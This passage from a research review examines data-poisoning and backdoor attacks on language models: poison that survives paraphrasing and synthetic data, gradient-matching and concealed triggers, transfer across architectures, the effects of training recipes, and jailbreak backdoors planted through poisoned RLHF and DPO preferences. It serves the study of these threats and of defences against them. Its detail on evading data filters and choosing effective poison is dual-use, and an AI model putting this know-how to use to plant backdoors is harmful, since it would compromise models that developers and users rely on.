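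Other poison can survive even thorough paraphrasing. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a fine-tuning attack that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. Unless stated otherwise, every example in the training set was poisoned. The attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A contractor who provides a whole fine-tuning dataset could poison that large a share, but someone who controls a few hundred web pages could not. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the attack, and Draganov and colleagues recommend them alongside checks on the data.

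### Poison in synthetic data

Many developers also train on text that another model has written from scratch. If that model is poisoned, its output might pass the poison on. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned models with existing methods and had them answer ordinary questions. Fewer than 0.1% of the answers contained the poison, even where the attack worked well on the poisoned model itself.

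A model poisoned to praise a certain politician shows its bias only when someone asks about that politician. Liang and colleagues examined more than 4.3 million questions from three public datasets used for post-training and found that between 0.00% and 0.24% of them concerned the subjects of the poison. They argue that even a poison rate of 40% in the first model would not help the attacker, because the attacker doesn't control which questions the next developer asks it.

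Paraphrasing a poisoned page tends to preserve the planted claim, because the claim is part of the text being rewritten. When a model instead generates text by answering a developer's questions, it repeats the claim only if a question brings it up.

Liang and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data strongly resists existing attacks. This is convincing for backdoors with a rare trigger, because ordinary questions will almost never contain the trigger. It is less reassuring for biases, because even a small share of a large dataset can be many examples. In their largest general-purpose set, 0.24% of the 939,343 questions, or about 2,250, concerned one of the poisoned subjects. If the first model gave a biased answer to most of these, the next model would train on well over a thousand consistent examples. A few dozen to a few hundred were enough in many of the fine-tuning experiments,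 though those experiments planted backdoors rather than opinions.

The same team also designed an attack that does spread through synthetic data, with success rates in the second model comparable to those in the first. The resistance seen with existing attacks is therefore not a general property of synthetic data.

### Which universal triggers survive?

A universal trigger must work whatever the prompt is about, so it can't depend on the prompt's subject. Paraphrasing preserves the subject but may change everything else, so it can remove the features that universal triggers tend to rely on.

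An attacker can add a rare string to any prompt as a trigger, but such strings rarely survive rewriting of the training data, and back-translating the prompt disables them more than half the time. The gibberish backdoor in the 250-document experiment used such a trigger, so the 250-document figure applies to developers who train on web text largely as they find it. Fixed sentences do only slightly better under back-translation, because the model has learned their exact words, and back-translation can change the wording even when it preserves the meaning.

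Sentence structure can serve as a trigger in most prompts, and it survives both word filters and back-translation. Rephrasing text into common sentence structures removes much of the trigger's effect. Rewriting text in the style of Wikipedia would probably weaken structural and style triggers for the same reason, but Graf's test did not include either type of trigger.

Triggers are most likely to survive when they are part of what the user is asking for. For example, a company name in a file path triggers Hu's command backdoor, and a paraphrase that dropped the name would point the agent to the wrong file. But such a trigger works only when the user's request happens to contain it.

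## How much does an attacker gain from knowing the model's architecture?

An attacker could write most of the poison described so far without access to a model, by writing documents that state or demonstrate the behavior they want. Other attacks use a computer to search for text that will push training toward the attacker's goal, even if the text looks unrelated to it. The search needs a surrogate model, so its success may depend on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim, the model under attack.

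### Poison in plain text

Hu and colleagues describe an attacker who knows nothing about how the developer builds the agent, including its architecture, tokenizer and chat format. The only assumption in the attacker's favour is that the poisoned documents enter the pretraining data at random positions. A commercial language model wrote the documents, and no step required the victim model's weights or gradients.

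Not knowing the developer's chat format did complicate one of the two kinds of poison. Documents that demonstrated the behaviour had to imitate a chat, so Hu and colleagues spread them over 32 public chat formats and left out the real one. Documents that stated the rule in prose didn't depend on the format, and they also planted the stronger backdoor. For the trigger based on file paths, knowing something about the users was more useful, since the attacker had to expect a certain company's name to appear in the paths.

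Graf and colleagues assume a similarly uninformed attacker, who can't see the training code, data or weights but can run the filtering tools that some developers publish and revise the planted text accordingly. The attacker may not need these tools, because replacing ordinary comments with planted ones had no significant effect on whether a page passed the filters.

Plain poison also works on models it was not designed for. Bowen's and Fu's teams each used the same poison on more than 20 models without adapting it to any architecture. Its effect varied between models, so an attacker who knew the model might choose a better dose, but would not need that knowledge to write the poison.

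### Choosing poison as a two-level problem

A developer who suspects a particular trigger can find plain poison with a text search, because the poisoned documents contain the trigger. To avoid this, the attacker needs examples that leave the trigger out but still teach the model to respond to it. Such examples are hard to guess, so researchers treat choosing them as a two-level optimisation problem.

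The inner level is the developer's training run, which finds the parameters that best fit the clean data and the poison P together:

θ*(P) = the θ that minimises L_train(clean data + P; θ).

The outer level is the attacker's choice of poison:

choose P to minimise L_attack(θ*(P)).

L_attack measures how far the trained model is from doing what the attacker wants. For a classifier of film reviews, it could be low when the model labels negative reviews of a certain film as positive. Finding the exact set of poison that minimizes L_attack would require a complete training run for every candidate set, which is far too much computation.

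Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, approximated the whole training run with a single step. They started with a clean surrogate that had parameters θ and calculated

θ′ = θ − η × (gradient of L_train on clean data and poison),

where η is the step size. They then worked out which changes to the poison would lower L_attack at θ′, changed one token, and repeated the process. The attacker does not know the victim's parameters, so they averaged the calculation over several surrogates that had started from different random weights and stopped training at different times.

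### Hiding the trigger

Wallace and colleagues assume the attacker knows the victim's architecture and something about its training data. In their version of the attack, the attacker also needs to know the tokenizer, because the poison must share no tokens with the trigger phrase. They tested the poison on new models with the same architecture but different random starting weights, so they did not test what happens when the attacker guesses the architecture wrong. They argue that attackers can often guess the architecture, since most developers in a field such as translation use the same basic design.

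They compared this concealed poison with open poison that contained the trigger. The table shows results for three tasks and also gives the amount of poison as a share of the number of training examples.

| Task | Training examples | Concealed poison | Result | Open poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling film reviews | 67,439 | 50 (0.07%) | 49% of triggered negative reviews labelled positive | 100% with 50 examples |
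| Continuing online comments | About 50,000 | 150 (0.3%) | Nearly 20% of texts about a product negative | Starts to work at about 50 examples |
| Translating German into English | 160,239 | 150 (0.09%) | Over 40% of triggered phrases mistranslated | 100% with more than 30 examples |

The first row covers one trigger, a film title, and concealed poison worked better for some triggers than for others. The share in that row also makes the dose look smaller than it was. Most of the 67,439 training examples are fragments of longer sentences, and without these fragments the 50 poisoned examples make up about 0.7% of the data. For translation, Wallace and colleagues relaxed the rule to let the poison contain one word from the phrase.

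In all three tasks, the concealed poison was weaker than the open poison. With 50 examples, hiding the film title cut the attacker's success rate by about half, even though the attacker knew the model's architecture.

### Matching gradients

Simulating training steps takes a lot of computation when an attacker uses many surrogates. MetaPoison, a 2020 attack on image classifiers, simulated two steps at a time on 24 surrogates. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this took as much computation as roughly 8,900 ordinary training passes over the data, and replaces the simulation with gradient matching.

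Let g_attack be the gradient of L_attack with respect to the model's parameters, and g_poison the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the poison. A small training step on the poison moves the parameters by −η × g_poison, so the attacker's loss changes by about

−η × |g_attack| × |g_poison| × cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, a developer who lowers the training loss also lowers the attacker's loss. The attacker keeps the surrogate's parameters fixed and adjusts the poison until cos φ is as large as possible.

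The attacker does this at only one setting of the parameters, but the victim passes through many others during training. Geiping and colleagues proved that the attacker's loss keeps falling if the angle between g_attack and the gradient of the whole training loss stays below 90 degrees by some fixed margin, and the training steps are small enough. Training then approaches a point where g_attack is zero, though the attack might still fail there. The proof assumes that the gradients stay aligned, and in one comparison they did so on average throughout the training of a poisoned network, while in a clean network they soon began to point in opposing directions.

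Gradient matching took less computation than MetaPoison and, in this comparison, was more effective. When both attacks altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images (500 images), gradient matching made a standard network called ResNet-18 misclassify the chosen photograph 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, Geiping and colleagues could make the poison in under four hours on one graphics processor, and they estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days.

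Optimisation was useful here because each poisoned image had to keep its correct label and look almost unchanged. Without those restrictions, as Geiping and colleagues point out, the attacker could add the chosen photograph to the training data with the wrong label, which would require no surrogate model.

### Why poison transfers between models

In these attacks, the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived a formula for what the attacker loses when the two models differ. Their attacker wants to raise a classifier's overall error and can shift a poisoned example by a small distance ε.

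Let v be the direction in which a shift would raise the victim's loss fastest, with a length equal to the rate of increase. The attacker can't calculate v and uses the corresponding direction s from the surrogate. If φ is the angle between v and s, the victim's loss rises by about

ε × |v| × cos φ.

An attacker who knew the victim completely would use v itself, so the angle would be zero and the loss would rise by ε × |v|.

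The attacker gains less as the angle grows. Suppose v is (2, 0) and the attacker can shift the example by 0.1. With full knowledge, the attacker shifts it by (0.1, 0), and the loss rises by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the surrogate's direction is 60 degrees off, the attacker instead shifts it by about (0.05, 0.087). Because v's second coordinate is 0, only the first coordinate of the shift affects the loss, which rises by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, half as much. At 90 degrees the shift would have no first-order effect, and at larger angles it would lower the loss, which helps the developer.

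With many dimensions, a surrogate unrelated to the victim would be almost useless, because two random directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, or 0.001 for a million dimensions. Poison transfers because the attacker benefits from whatever the surrogate and the victim share, and models trained for similar tasks on similar data have something in common.

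The length of v represents the victim's sensitivity, which limits even an attacker with full knowledge. Demontis and colleagues found that more strongly regularised classifiers were less sensitive than others of the same type. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large weights. A developer can therefore weaken an attack by regularising the model more strongly, without keeping any of its details secret.

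The surrogate's complexity also matters. For poisoning, the best surrogates were generally about as strongly regularised as the victim, whereas simple surrogates worked best when the attacker wanted to fool a finished classifier with altered inputs. One reason to expect simple surrogates to work well is that a very flexible one may change considerably when it trains on a different sample of the same kind of data, so the attacker can end up exploiting a quirk that the victim doesn't share.

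In the main poisoning test, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers on 500 images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9 and added up to 125 poisoned images, or 20% of the resulting training set. The better the surrogate's direction matched the victim's, the closer the attack came to the damage possible with full knowledge. Attacks built on a few surrogates did more damage than a direct attack on the victim, which should be impossible under the formula. But the formula covers only small shifts, and in a longer search a smoother surrogate can lead the attacker to more damaging poison.

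Neural networks were fairly resistant to poison designed using simple linear surrogates. In a second test, on faces, strongly and weakly regularised surrogates did not differ significantly, perhaps because each training set had only 300 images. These experiments used tiny datasets, very high poison rates and attacks aimed at general damage. They show which properties matter for transfer, but not how much an attacker would lose by guessing a language model's architecture wrongly.

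### Measured losses on image classifiers

Geiping and colleagues measured that loss for image classifiers. They altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and tested the poison on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, which are similar in design, and on VGG11, an older architecture. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in 100 trials. The success rates are lower than in the comparison with MetaPoison because the pixel changes were smaller.

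| Surrogates | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18 models | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

When the attacker used a single ResNet-18, the success rate fell moderately on the victim with a similar architecture and by more than four-fifths on VGG11. Gradient alignment may have fallen less than the success rate did. A trial succeeds only if the network gives the photograph the attacker's chosen label, so a moderately weaker attack can turn many narrow successes into failures.

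Adding three more ResNet-18 surrogates made no real difference to the attack's success rate on VGG11, but using a mix of architectures raised it to 35%. An attacker who didn't know which of the three architectures the developer would use could therefore target all of them with the same poison. However, every victim in this test had the same architecture as two of the six surrogates, so the result doesn't show that a mixed group would work against a fourth architecture.

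The researchers also uploaded poisoned ImageNet data to a Google service that trains classifiers without revealing their architecture. They used a ResNet-18 surrogate to make the poison and altered 0.1% of the images, or about 950. In all five runs, the attacker's label was among the model's five most likely answers for the chosen photograph, but it came first in only one run. They tested only one photograph and had to change the pixels more than in their other ImageNet tests. Even so, the poison had some effect on a model the attacker knew almost nothing about. The researchers also cite MetaPoison's earlier success against the same service with CIFAR-10.

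### Gradient matching in pretraining

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, applied gradient matching to language models pretrained from scratch. They wanted to help dataset publishers find out whether a company had trained on their data. The publisher can add poison that makes the model associate a secret prompt with a secret response, and then test the finished model for the association. Both secrets are random tokens, and the secret sequence never appears in the training data.

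The publisher has to know a lot about the victim model. Bouaziz and colleagues assume that the publisher knows the model's architecture and tokenizer, and they made the poison with a clean surrogate trained with settings similar to the victim's.

The researchers chose four secrets, each a prompt paired with a one-token response. They trained a 360-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens, of which about 150,000 (0.003%) were poisoned. After training, they gave the model each secret prompt and checked whether the correct response was among its 20 most likely next tokens. They reported the result as a p-value, the chance that a model trained without the poison would do at least as well. The lowest p-value was about 10⁻¹⁴.

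Such a small p-value is strong evidence that the model trained on the poison, but it doesn't mean that the attack was equally strong. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a random token has only a 0.04% chance of being in the model's top 20 guesses. If four one-token responses are all in the top 20, the p-value is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. In the best-known result, a 1.4-billion-parameter model reached about 10⁻⁵⁵ with four responses of five tokens each, which implies that about 17 of the 20 tokens were in the top 20. Fewer than 500,000 of the model's 10 billion training tokens, or less than 0.005%, were poison.

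The p-values also don't show how few secrets the transfer test involved. Bouaziz and colleagues made poison with surrogates of three sizes and tested it on models of the same three sizes. The table shows the results for the smallest victim model, which has 135 million parameters, when they checked its ten most likely tokens. The last column is calculated from the p-values.

| Surrogate | p-value | Secrets the model had learned |
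|---|---|---|
| 135M | 8.13 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 of 4 |
| 360M | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 of 4 |
| 1.4B | 3.37 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 of 4 |

The poison transferred between model sizes, and the surrogate that matched the victim exactly did worst. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that poison from larger models works better on smaller ones. This may be true, but the test used four secrets, and neighbouring rows differ by only one. Bouaziz and colleagues also describe the publisher as not knowing the architecture, but all three models share a design and differ only in size.

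Bouaziz and colleagues did not test a victim with a different tokenizer, and they warn that the poison might not transfer to one. The search produces a sequence of tokens, which the attacker has to publish as text. Another tokenizer may split that text differently, so the victim would train on a different sequence, whose gradient might no longer match. This can happen even with the same tokenizer, because turning random tokens into text and back often gives different tokens, so they had to convert each secret prompt to text and back before using it. Poison in ordinary prose should suffer less, since its meaning doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the words.

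### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An attack that uses subliminal learning can fail entirely if the model that writes the training data is not closely related to the model that trains on it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on the lists picked up the trait, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. This happened only when the two models had the same or a closely matched base model. Draganov and colleagues note that the effect fell almost to zero when a Qwen model trained on data from GPT-4o, which belongs to a different family.

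Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models with a shared starting point. The idea can be seen in a simple linear model whose output for an input a is a · θ. The teacher starts with parameters θ₀, and a small change u gives it the trait. A student that also starts at θ₀ then trains to imitate the teacher on an unrelated input a. Their outputs differ by a · u, so a training step moves the student by

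η × (a · u) × a.

To see whether this brings the student closer to the trait, take the dot product of the step with u:

η × (a · u)².

A square can't be negative, so for any input, the step either moves the student partly in the direction of the trait or doesn't move it in that direction at all.

A student that starts at different parameters θ₁ also tries to copy all the other differences between itself and the teacher. The dot product becomes

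η × (a · u)² + η × (a · u) × (a · (θ₀ − θ₁)).

The second term can be positive or negative, and it is usually much larger in magnitude than the first because u is small, so the student may move towards the trait or away from it. If the two models have different architectures, their parameters don't even correspond to each other.

The theorem guarantees only the direction of a small step of imitation, not that the student will acquire a noticeable trait. But it shows that knowing the victim's exact base model would be valuable when the developer fine-tunes a publicly available one, because the attacker can use the same model. If the developer instead pretrains a model from new random weights, the attacker can't match them in advance. Not every hidden attack on fine-tuning data needs a shared base, since Draganov and colleagues report that Phantom Transfer, their modification of subliminal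 learning, works across different model families.

### Concealment, reliability and dose

The clearest benefit of knowing the model is that the attacker can hide the poison from certain checks. Bouaziz and colleagues kept their secrets out of the training data, so a search for them would have found nothing. But their poison was mostly disjointed words, and a standard quality classifier rated every sample as low quality. Many developers already filter web text this way, so an attacker might do better with fluent prose that mentions the trigger.

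The film-review poison was harder to find. Wallace and colleagues ranked the training examples by the probability a language model assigned them, lowest first. Checking the first 622, about 9% of the total, would have uncovered only 18 of the 50 poisoned examples. Ranking them by similarity to misclassified reviews worked better, but a developer would still have had to check 1,555 examples to find 42 of the poisoned ones, and would have needed to know the trigger already.

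Knowing the architecture also makes optimised poison more reliable, as the results on VGG11 show. A developer could try to prevent this by keeping the architecture secret, but attackers can often guess it or use several surrogate models. Bouaziz and colleagues point out that nearly all language models use variants of one design, the Transformer, and that some companies publish their tokenizers even when they keep their models private. Secrecy doesn't protect against plain poison, because the attacker writes it without knowing the architecture.

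There is much less evidence that knowing the architecture lets an attacker use less poison. In Bouaziz's experiment, gradient matching beat a simpler hidden method, which scattered pairs of tokens from the secret prompt and response through random text. At the same dose of 0.003%, the simpler method gave p-values no lower than 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to at most one secret in four. But inserting the secret sequences openly worked better than either method, and open poison also beat concealed poison in all of Wallace's tasks.

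Bouaziz's team poisoned a 360-million-parameter model with 150,000 tokens, fewer than the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents, but the two attacks had very different aims. Bouaziz's had to make four tokens more likely after four fixed prompts, while Souly's had to make the model produce whole passages of gibberish. A fairer test would optimise poison that is allowed to contain its trigger and compare it with handwritten poison for the same behaviour. Neither Wallace's nor Bouaziz's team did this, so we don't know from their results whether a well-informed attacker who didn't care about concealment could succeed with fewer documents.

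## How much does success depend on the optimiser and the training recipe?

An attacker who guesses the architecture correctly still doesn't know the learning rate, the batch size, the optimiser or the order of the training data. Some of these settings change the amount of poison needed severalfold, while others barely affect it. Poison written in plain text loses much less of its effect under an unfamiliar training recipe than poison optimised on a surrogate model.

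### The learning rate

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples to switch to German, varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The ASR passed 80% with 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate, but it took 90 poisoned examples at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth as high.

Cutting the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed only about 4.5 times. If each example's effect were proportional to the learning rate, the attack would have needed about 320. A lower learning rate therefore gives a developer some protection, but less than proportional scaling would.

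Attacking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also took more poison at lower learning rates. Lowering the learning rate gradually during training, as many developers do, made little difference when the poisoned examples were scattered at random.

The learning rate seemed to matter less in pretraining. Souly and colleagues tested three Pythia checkpoints at the same low learning rate, then repeated the test with the rate each checkpoint had originally used. The backdoor took roughly the same number of batches to appear both times, though the results for the earliest checkpoint were noisier in the second test. But each batch consisted of 1,024 poisoned sequences, so the test was too coarse to detect a difference of a few hundred examples.

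### Poison at the start or the end of fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also varied where the poison appeared in Llama's fine-tuning data. They put the harmful requests all at the start of the run, all at the end, or shuffled among the harmless examples. These requests included both the poisoned ones and the matching ones that the model was meant to refuse.

| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
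|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Most effective | Most effective |
| First | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| Last | Effective with 100 or more poisoned examples | Ineffective |

Poison placed at the start of training mostly failed because training on the harmless examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poison placed at the end avoided this problem, but when the learning rate fell during training, the final updates were too small for the model to learn much from it.

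With a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples planted a backdoor when they came at the start of the run, but not when they came at the end. Some of the backdoor survived the rest of the run. The model also needed fewer poisoned examples at the end if it had first trained on 1,000 harmless examples instead of 10,000. The harmless training made the backdoor harder to learn, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

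This seems to conflict with their Pythia result, in which earlier clean training gave no protection. However, the Pythia models received thousands of poisoned sequences, and clean training protected Llama only at low doses. The same effect might appear in pretraining at a dose near the minimum.

An attacker who posts text on the web can't choose when in training the model sees it, but developers usually shuffle their data, which helps the attacker. If a contractor's data arrived in one block, a developer could train on it first and on trusted data afterwards. This would probably weaken any backdoor the block introduced, but it might also weaken the useful things the model learned from it.

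### Several poisoned examples in one batch

Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia's pretraining to test whether it matters how poison is spread over batches. Poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and they inserted a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth.

At a given density, the attack took about the same number of poisoned sequences whether the poisoned batches were consecutive or separated by four clean ones. It took more poisoned sequences at higher densities.

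This fits their untested suggestion that the number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data matters. With 1,024 sequences in a batch, about 1,000 poisoned sequences are spread over ten batches at a density of 10% but only two at 50%. Denser batches reached a high ASR in slightly fewer steps, so the extra poisoned examples in each batch helped, but apparently not much.

This is unlikely to affect a real attack on pretraining data. If an attacker's 250 documents were scattered at random among Pythia's 143,000 batches, the chance of at least two sharing a batch would be about 20%, so random placement already spreads them almost as widely as possible.

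### How SGD and Adam treat a rare signal

The choice of optimiser could matter more for poison than for ordinary text, because poison is so rare. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight by the learning rate times the average gradient over the batch. If one example in a batch of B is poisoned and produces a gradient g on some weight, its contribution is

learning rate × g ÷ B.

In a batch of 1,024, the poison moves the weight about a thousandth as far as it would in a batch of one, unless the developer raises the learning rate to compensate.

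Adam, which developers use for most language models, keeps two running averages for every weight. With commonly used decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95, it updates them at each step as follows, where G is the batch's average gradient on that weight:

m = 0.9 × (old m) + 0.1 × G

v = 0.95 × (old v) + 0.05 × G²

It then moves the weight by the learning rate times m ÷ √v, in the direction that lowers the loss.

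Suppose a weight receives no gradient from clean text, so both averages start at zero, and then one poisoned example arrives, giving G = g ÷ B. Then m is 0.1 × G and √v is about 0.22 × G, so the weight moves by about 0.45 learning rates. Both g and B cancel out, so the step is the same size in a batch of 1,024 as in a batch of one. This ignores a small constant that Adam adds to √v, which would shrink the step if the gradient were extremely small. The weight keeps moving afterwards because m fades gradually, and in total it moves by about 5.8 learning rates.

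The size of the first step also depends on Adam's decay rates. If the second is 0.999, the usual default, the first step is about 3.2 times the learning rate, seven times as large as with the earlier value. An attacker would not normally know which value the developer had chosen.

This calculation is only an illustration, since few weights in a real network respond only to a trigger. If clean text also produces gradients on the weight, those gradients largely determine √v, and the poison's contribution again shrinks as the batch grows.

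The illustration also fits only part of what Souly's team found. It predicts that five identical poisoned examples in one batch move the weight no further than one does, which agrees with the finding that putting many poisoned examples in a batch wastes poison. But it also predicts that the model should need less than half as much poison when the poisoned batches are spaced out. If every batch contained poison, the weight would soon settle at moving one learning rate per poisoned batch, while with poison in every fifth batch it would move about 2.2 learning rates per poisoned batch. In the experiment, the model needed about the same amount of poison in both cases.

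The closest evidence comes from research on rare words. According to *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), SGD falls behind Adam because it makes slow progress on rare tokens, which together make up a large part of the data. Giving rare tokens more weight in the loss improved SGD's performance. The gap also appeared in a simple linear model, so it doesn't depend on the details of a Transformer.

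*Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) studies this kind of imbalance mathematically, using a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. The imbalance in real text is large because a token's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ k, where k is its frequency rank. The thousandth most common token is therefore about a thousand times rarer than the most common one.

Token rarity can't fully explain why SGD does worse than Adam, because batch size also matters. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) compares SGD and Adam at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024, with tokens sorted into ten groups by frequency. Rare tokens were just as rare at both batch sizes, but they caused no particular problem for SGD with small batches. With large batches, SGD did worse than Adam on common tokens as well as rare ones.

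These three papers make it plausible that a model trained with SGD on large batches would need more poison than one trained with Adam. But none of them involves poison, and learning to predict a rare word differs from learning what to write after a rare trigger. A direct test would train the same language model on the same poison once with each optimiser, and tune each learning rate separately so that the comparison doesn't just measure which optimiser takes larger steps.

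The optimiser may also affect how badly poison harms performance on clean text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* includes a theory of training time in which the optimiser rescales the curvature of the loss and so helps determine which directions are flat.

### Early tests on image classifiers

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of the training recipe more directly, using image classifiers. It reproduced four published attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers and then changed one part of the setup at a time.

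All four attacks use a surrogate network to make small changes to training images. Feature collision changes an image so that the network's internal representation of it resembles that of the photograph the attacker wants misclassified. Convex polytope surrounds that photograph's representation with those of several poisoned images. The other two attacks are backdoors triggered by a small patch. The clean-label backdoor puts the patch on altered training images that keep their correct labels, while the hidden-trigger backdoor keeps the patch out of the training data. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in about 100 trials.

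| Setup | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| With augmentation, Adam | 42% | 37% | Not tested | Not tested |
| With augmentation, SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change) | 80% | 18% |
| Victim unlike the surrogate | 4% | 16% | 86% (no change) | 2% |

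(The rows with augmentation also rescale the input data, a standard step called normalisation. The main text of the paper gives 19% instead of 12% for convex polytope with SGD.)

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. The table supports this for the convex polytope attack, but the feature collision attack succeeded slightly more often with SGD than with Adam. That difference could be due to chance. The learning rate and its schedule changed along with the optimiser, so even the convex polytope result doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect. Augmentation had a larger and more consistent effect, cutting every attack's success rate by at least 40 percentage points.

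Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested whether the poisoned share of the data predicts success. They held it at 1% and increased the dataset from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor rose from 6% to 92%. They therefore argued, five years before the 250-document experiment, that a percentage alone is not a fair measure of an attacker's budget. Their results also don't support the idea that a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough at any dataset size, because convex polytope got weaker even as that number rose a hundredfold.

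They then proposed a standard benchmark with ordinary augmentation, small pixel changes and SGD. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks from scratch with 500 poisoned images, these four attacks and a fifth succeeded less than 3% of the time. Gradient matching succeeded in 26% of trials, averaged over three architectures. Geiping's team had designed it for training from scratch, whereas several older attacks assumed the victim would only fine-tune an existing network.

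These attacks and networks are too old to provide much evidence about how vulnerable a language model is, but the results show that a high success rate for optimised poison may hold only for the training recipe used in the test.

### Poisoned preferences with PPO and DPO

Preference training allows a closer comparison, because researchers have tried much the same attack on the same dataset with two training methods. In the older method, the developer first trains a reward model to score answers, using people's choices between pairs of answers. The assistant then writes its own answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring ones more likely. The newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs.

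Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, attacked the training method that uses a reward model. They used about 42,500 pairs of answers that people had compared for harmlessness. In some pairs they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels, so the more harmful answer counted as better. The attacker wanted a trigger that would make the assistant comply with any harmful request.

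The reward model was easy to poison. Without poison, a 7-billion-parameter version preferred the safer answer in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the data, reduced that rate to 42.5% for pairs with the trigger, while the rate for pairs without it was about 74%. Poisoning 5% of the data reduced the rate for triggered pairs to 28%.

The assistant was much harder to poison. In both the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the backdoor appeared after PPO only when the attacker poisoned 5% of the pairs, or about 2,100. Poisoning 3% was enough if the poisoned prompts all covered one harmful topic, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics.

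Running two passes of PPO instead of one also made the attack work at a 3% poison rate, though less well than at 5%. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees, since the model sees more of these prompts in two passes at 3% than in one pass at 5%. But the reward model also responded less reliably to the trigger at 3%, where it still preferred the safer answer in 38% of triggered pairs. The comparison therefore changed the quality of the reward as well as the number of poisoned prompts.

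PPO's robustness may have several causes. The attacker can supply prompts and label the pairs that train the reward model, but can't write or label the answers the assistant produces during PPO. A poisoned reward has little to reinforce if the assistant rarely writes a harmful answer. People also often disagree about which answer is safer, so the method already has to tolerate many wrong labels.

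Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, repeated the label-swapping attack with DPO. They report that DPO needs only 0.5% poison, compared with at least 4% for PPO, but the 0.5% figure applies only when the attacker uses a model trained on the clean data to choose which pairs to poison. When they chose the pairs at random, DPO also needed 4% to 5%.

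The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B after five passes over the data. GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers to triggered prompts were, from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned pairs | Chosen at random | Chosen with the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| About 43 (0.1%) | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| About 212 (0.5%) | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| About 425 (1%) | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| About 1,700 (4%) | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| About 2,130 (5%) | 2.93 | 4.32 |

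By this measure, 212 chosen pairs did as much harm as 1,700 random ones, though a clean reward model scored the harm from the chosen pairs somewhat lower (2.46 against 3.02). The advantage of chosen pairs also took time to develop. After two passes at 0.5%, the GPT-4 ratings were 2.09 for chosen pairs and 1.99 for random ones.

The attacker's method was to pick the pairs on which the clean model most strongly preferred the safer answer. DPO gives each pair a weight of

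1 ÷ (1 + exp(s)),

where s measures how much more the model has come to favour the answer labelled better during training. If s is 3, the weight is about 5%, because the model has little left to learn from the pair. Swapping the labels changes s to −3 and raises the weight to 95%. A pair on which the model is undecided has a weight of 50% either way.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a swapped pair has at most twice the weight of an undecided one, and all pairs start at 50% since the model hasn't yet changed. The chosen pairs may also contain more plainly harmful answers, which would teach the behaviour more clearly. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

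The team that tested DPO suspects that selecting which examples to poison helps less against PPO because PPO learns in two stages. When Rando and Tramèr chose the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, their reward model learned the backdoor about as well as it did from random pairs. The random results for DPO also cast doubt on the explanation that PPO is robust mainly because the attacker doesn't control the answers it trains on. DPO trains directly on the harmful answers in the dataset, so if that explanation were right, random poison should have worked better with DPO. Still, the two teams used different numbers of training passes and measures of success, so a moderate difference between the methods could have gone unnoticed.

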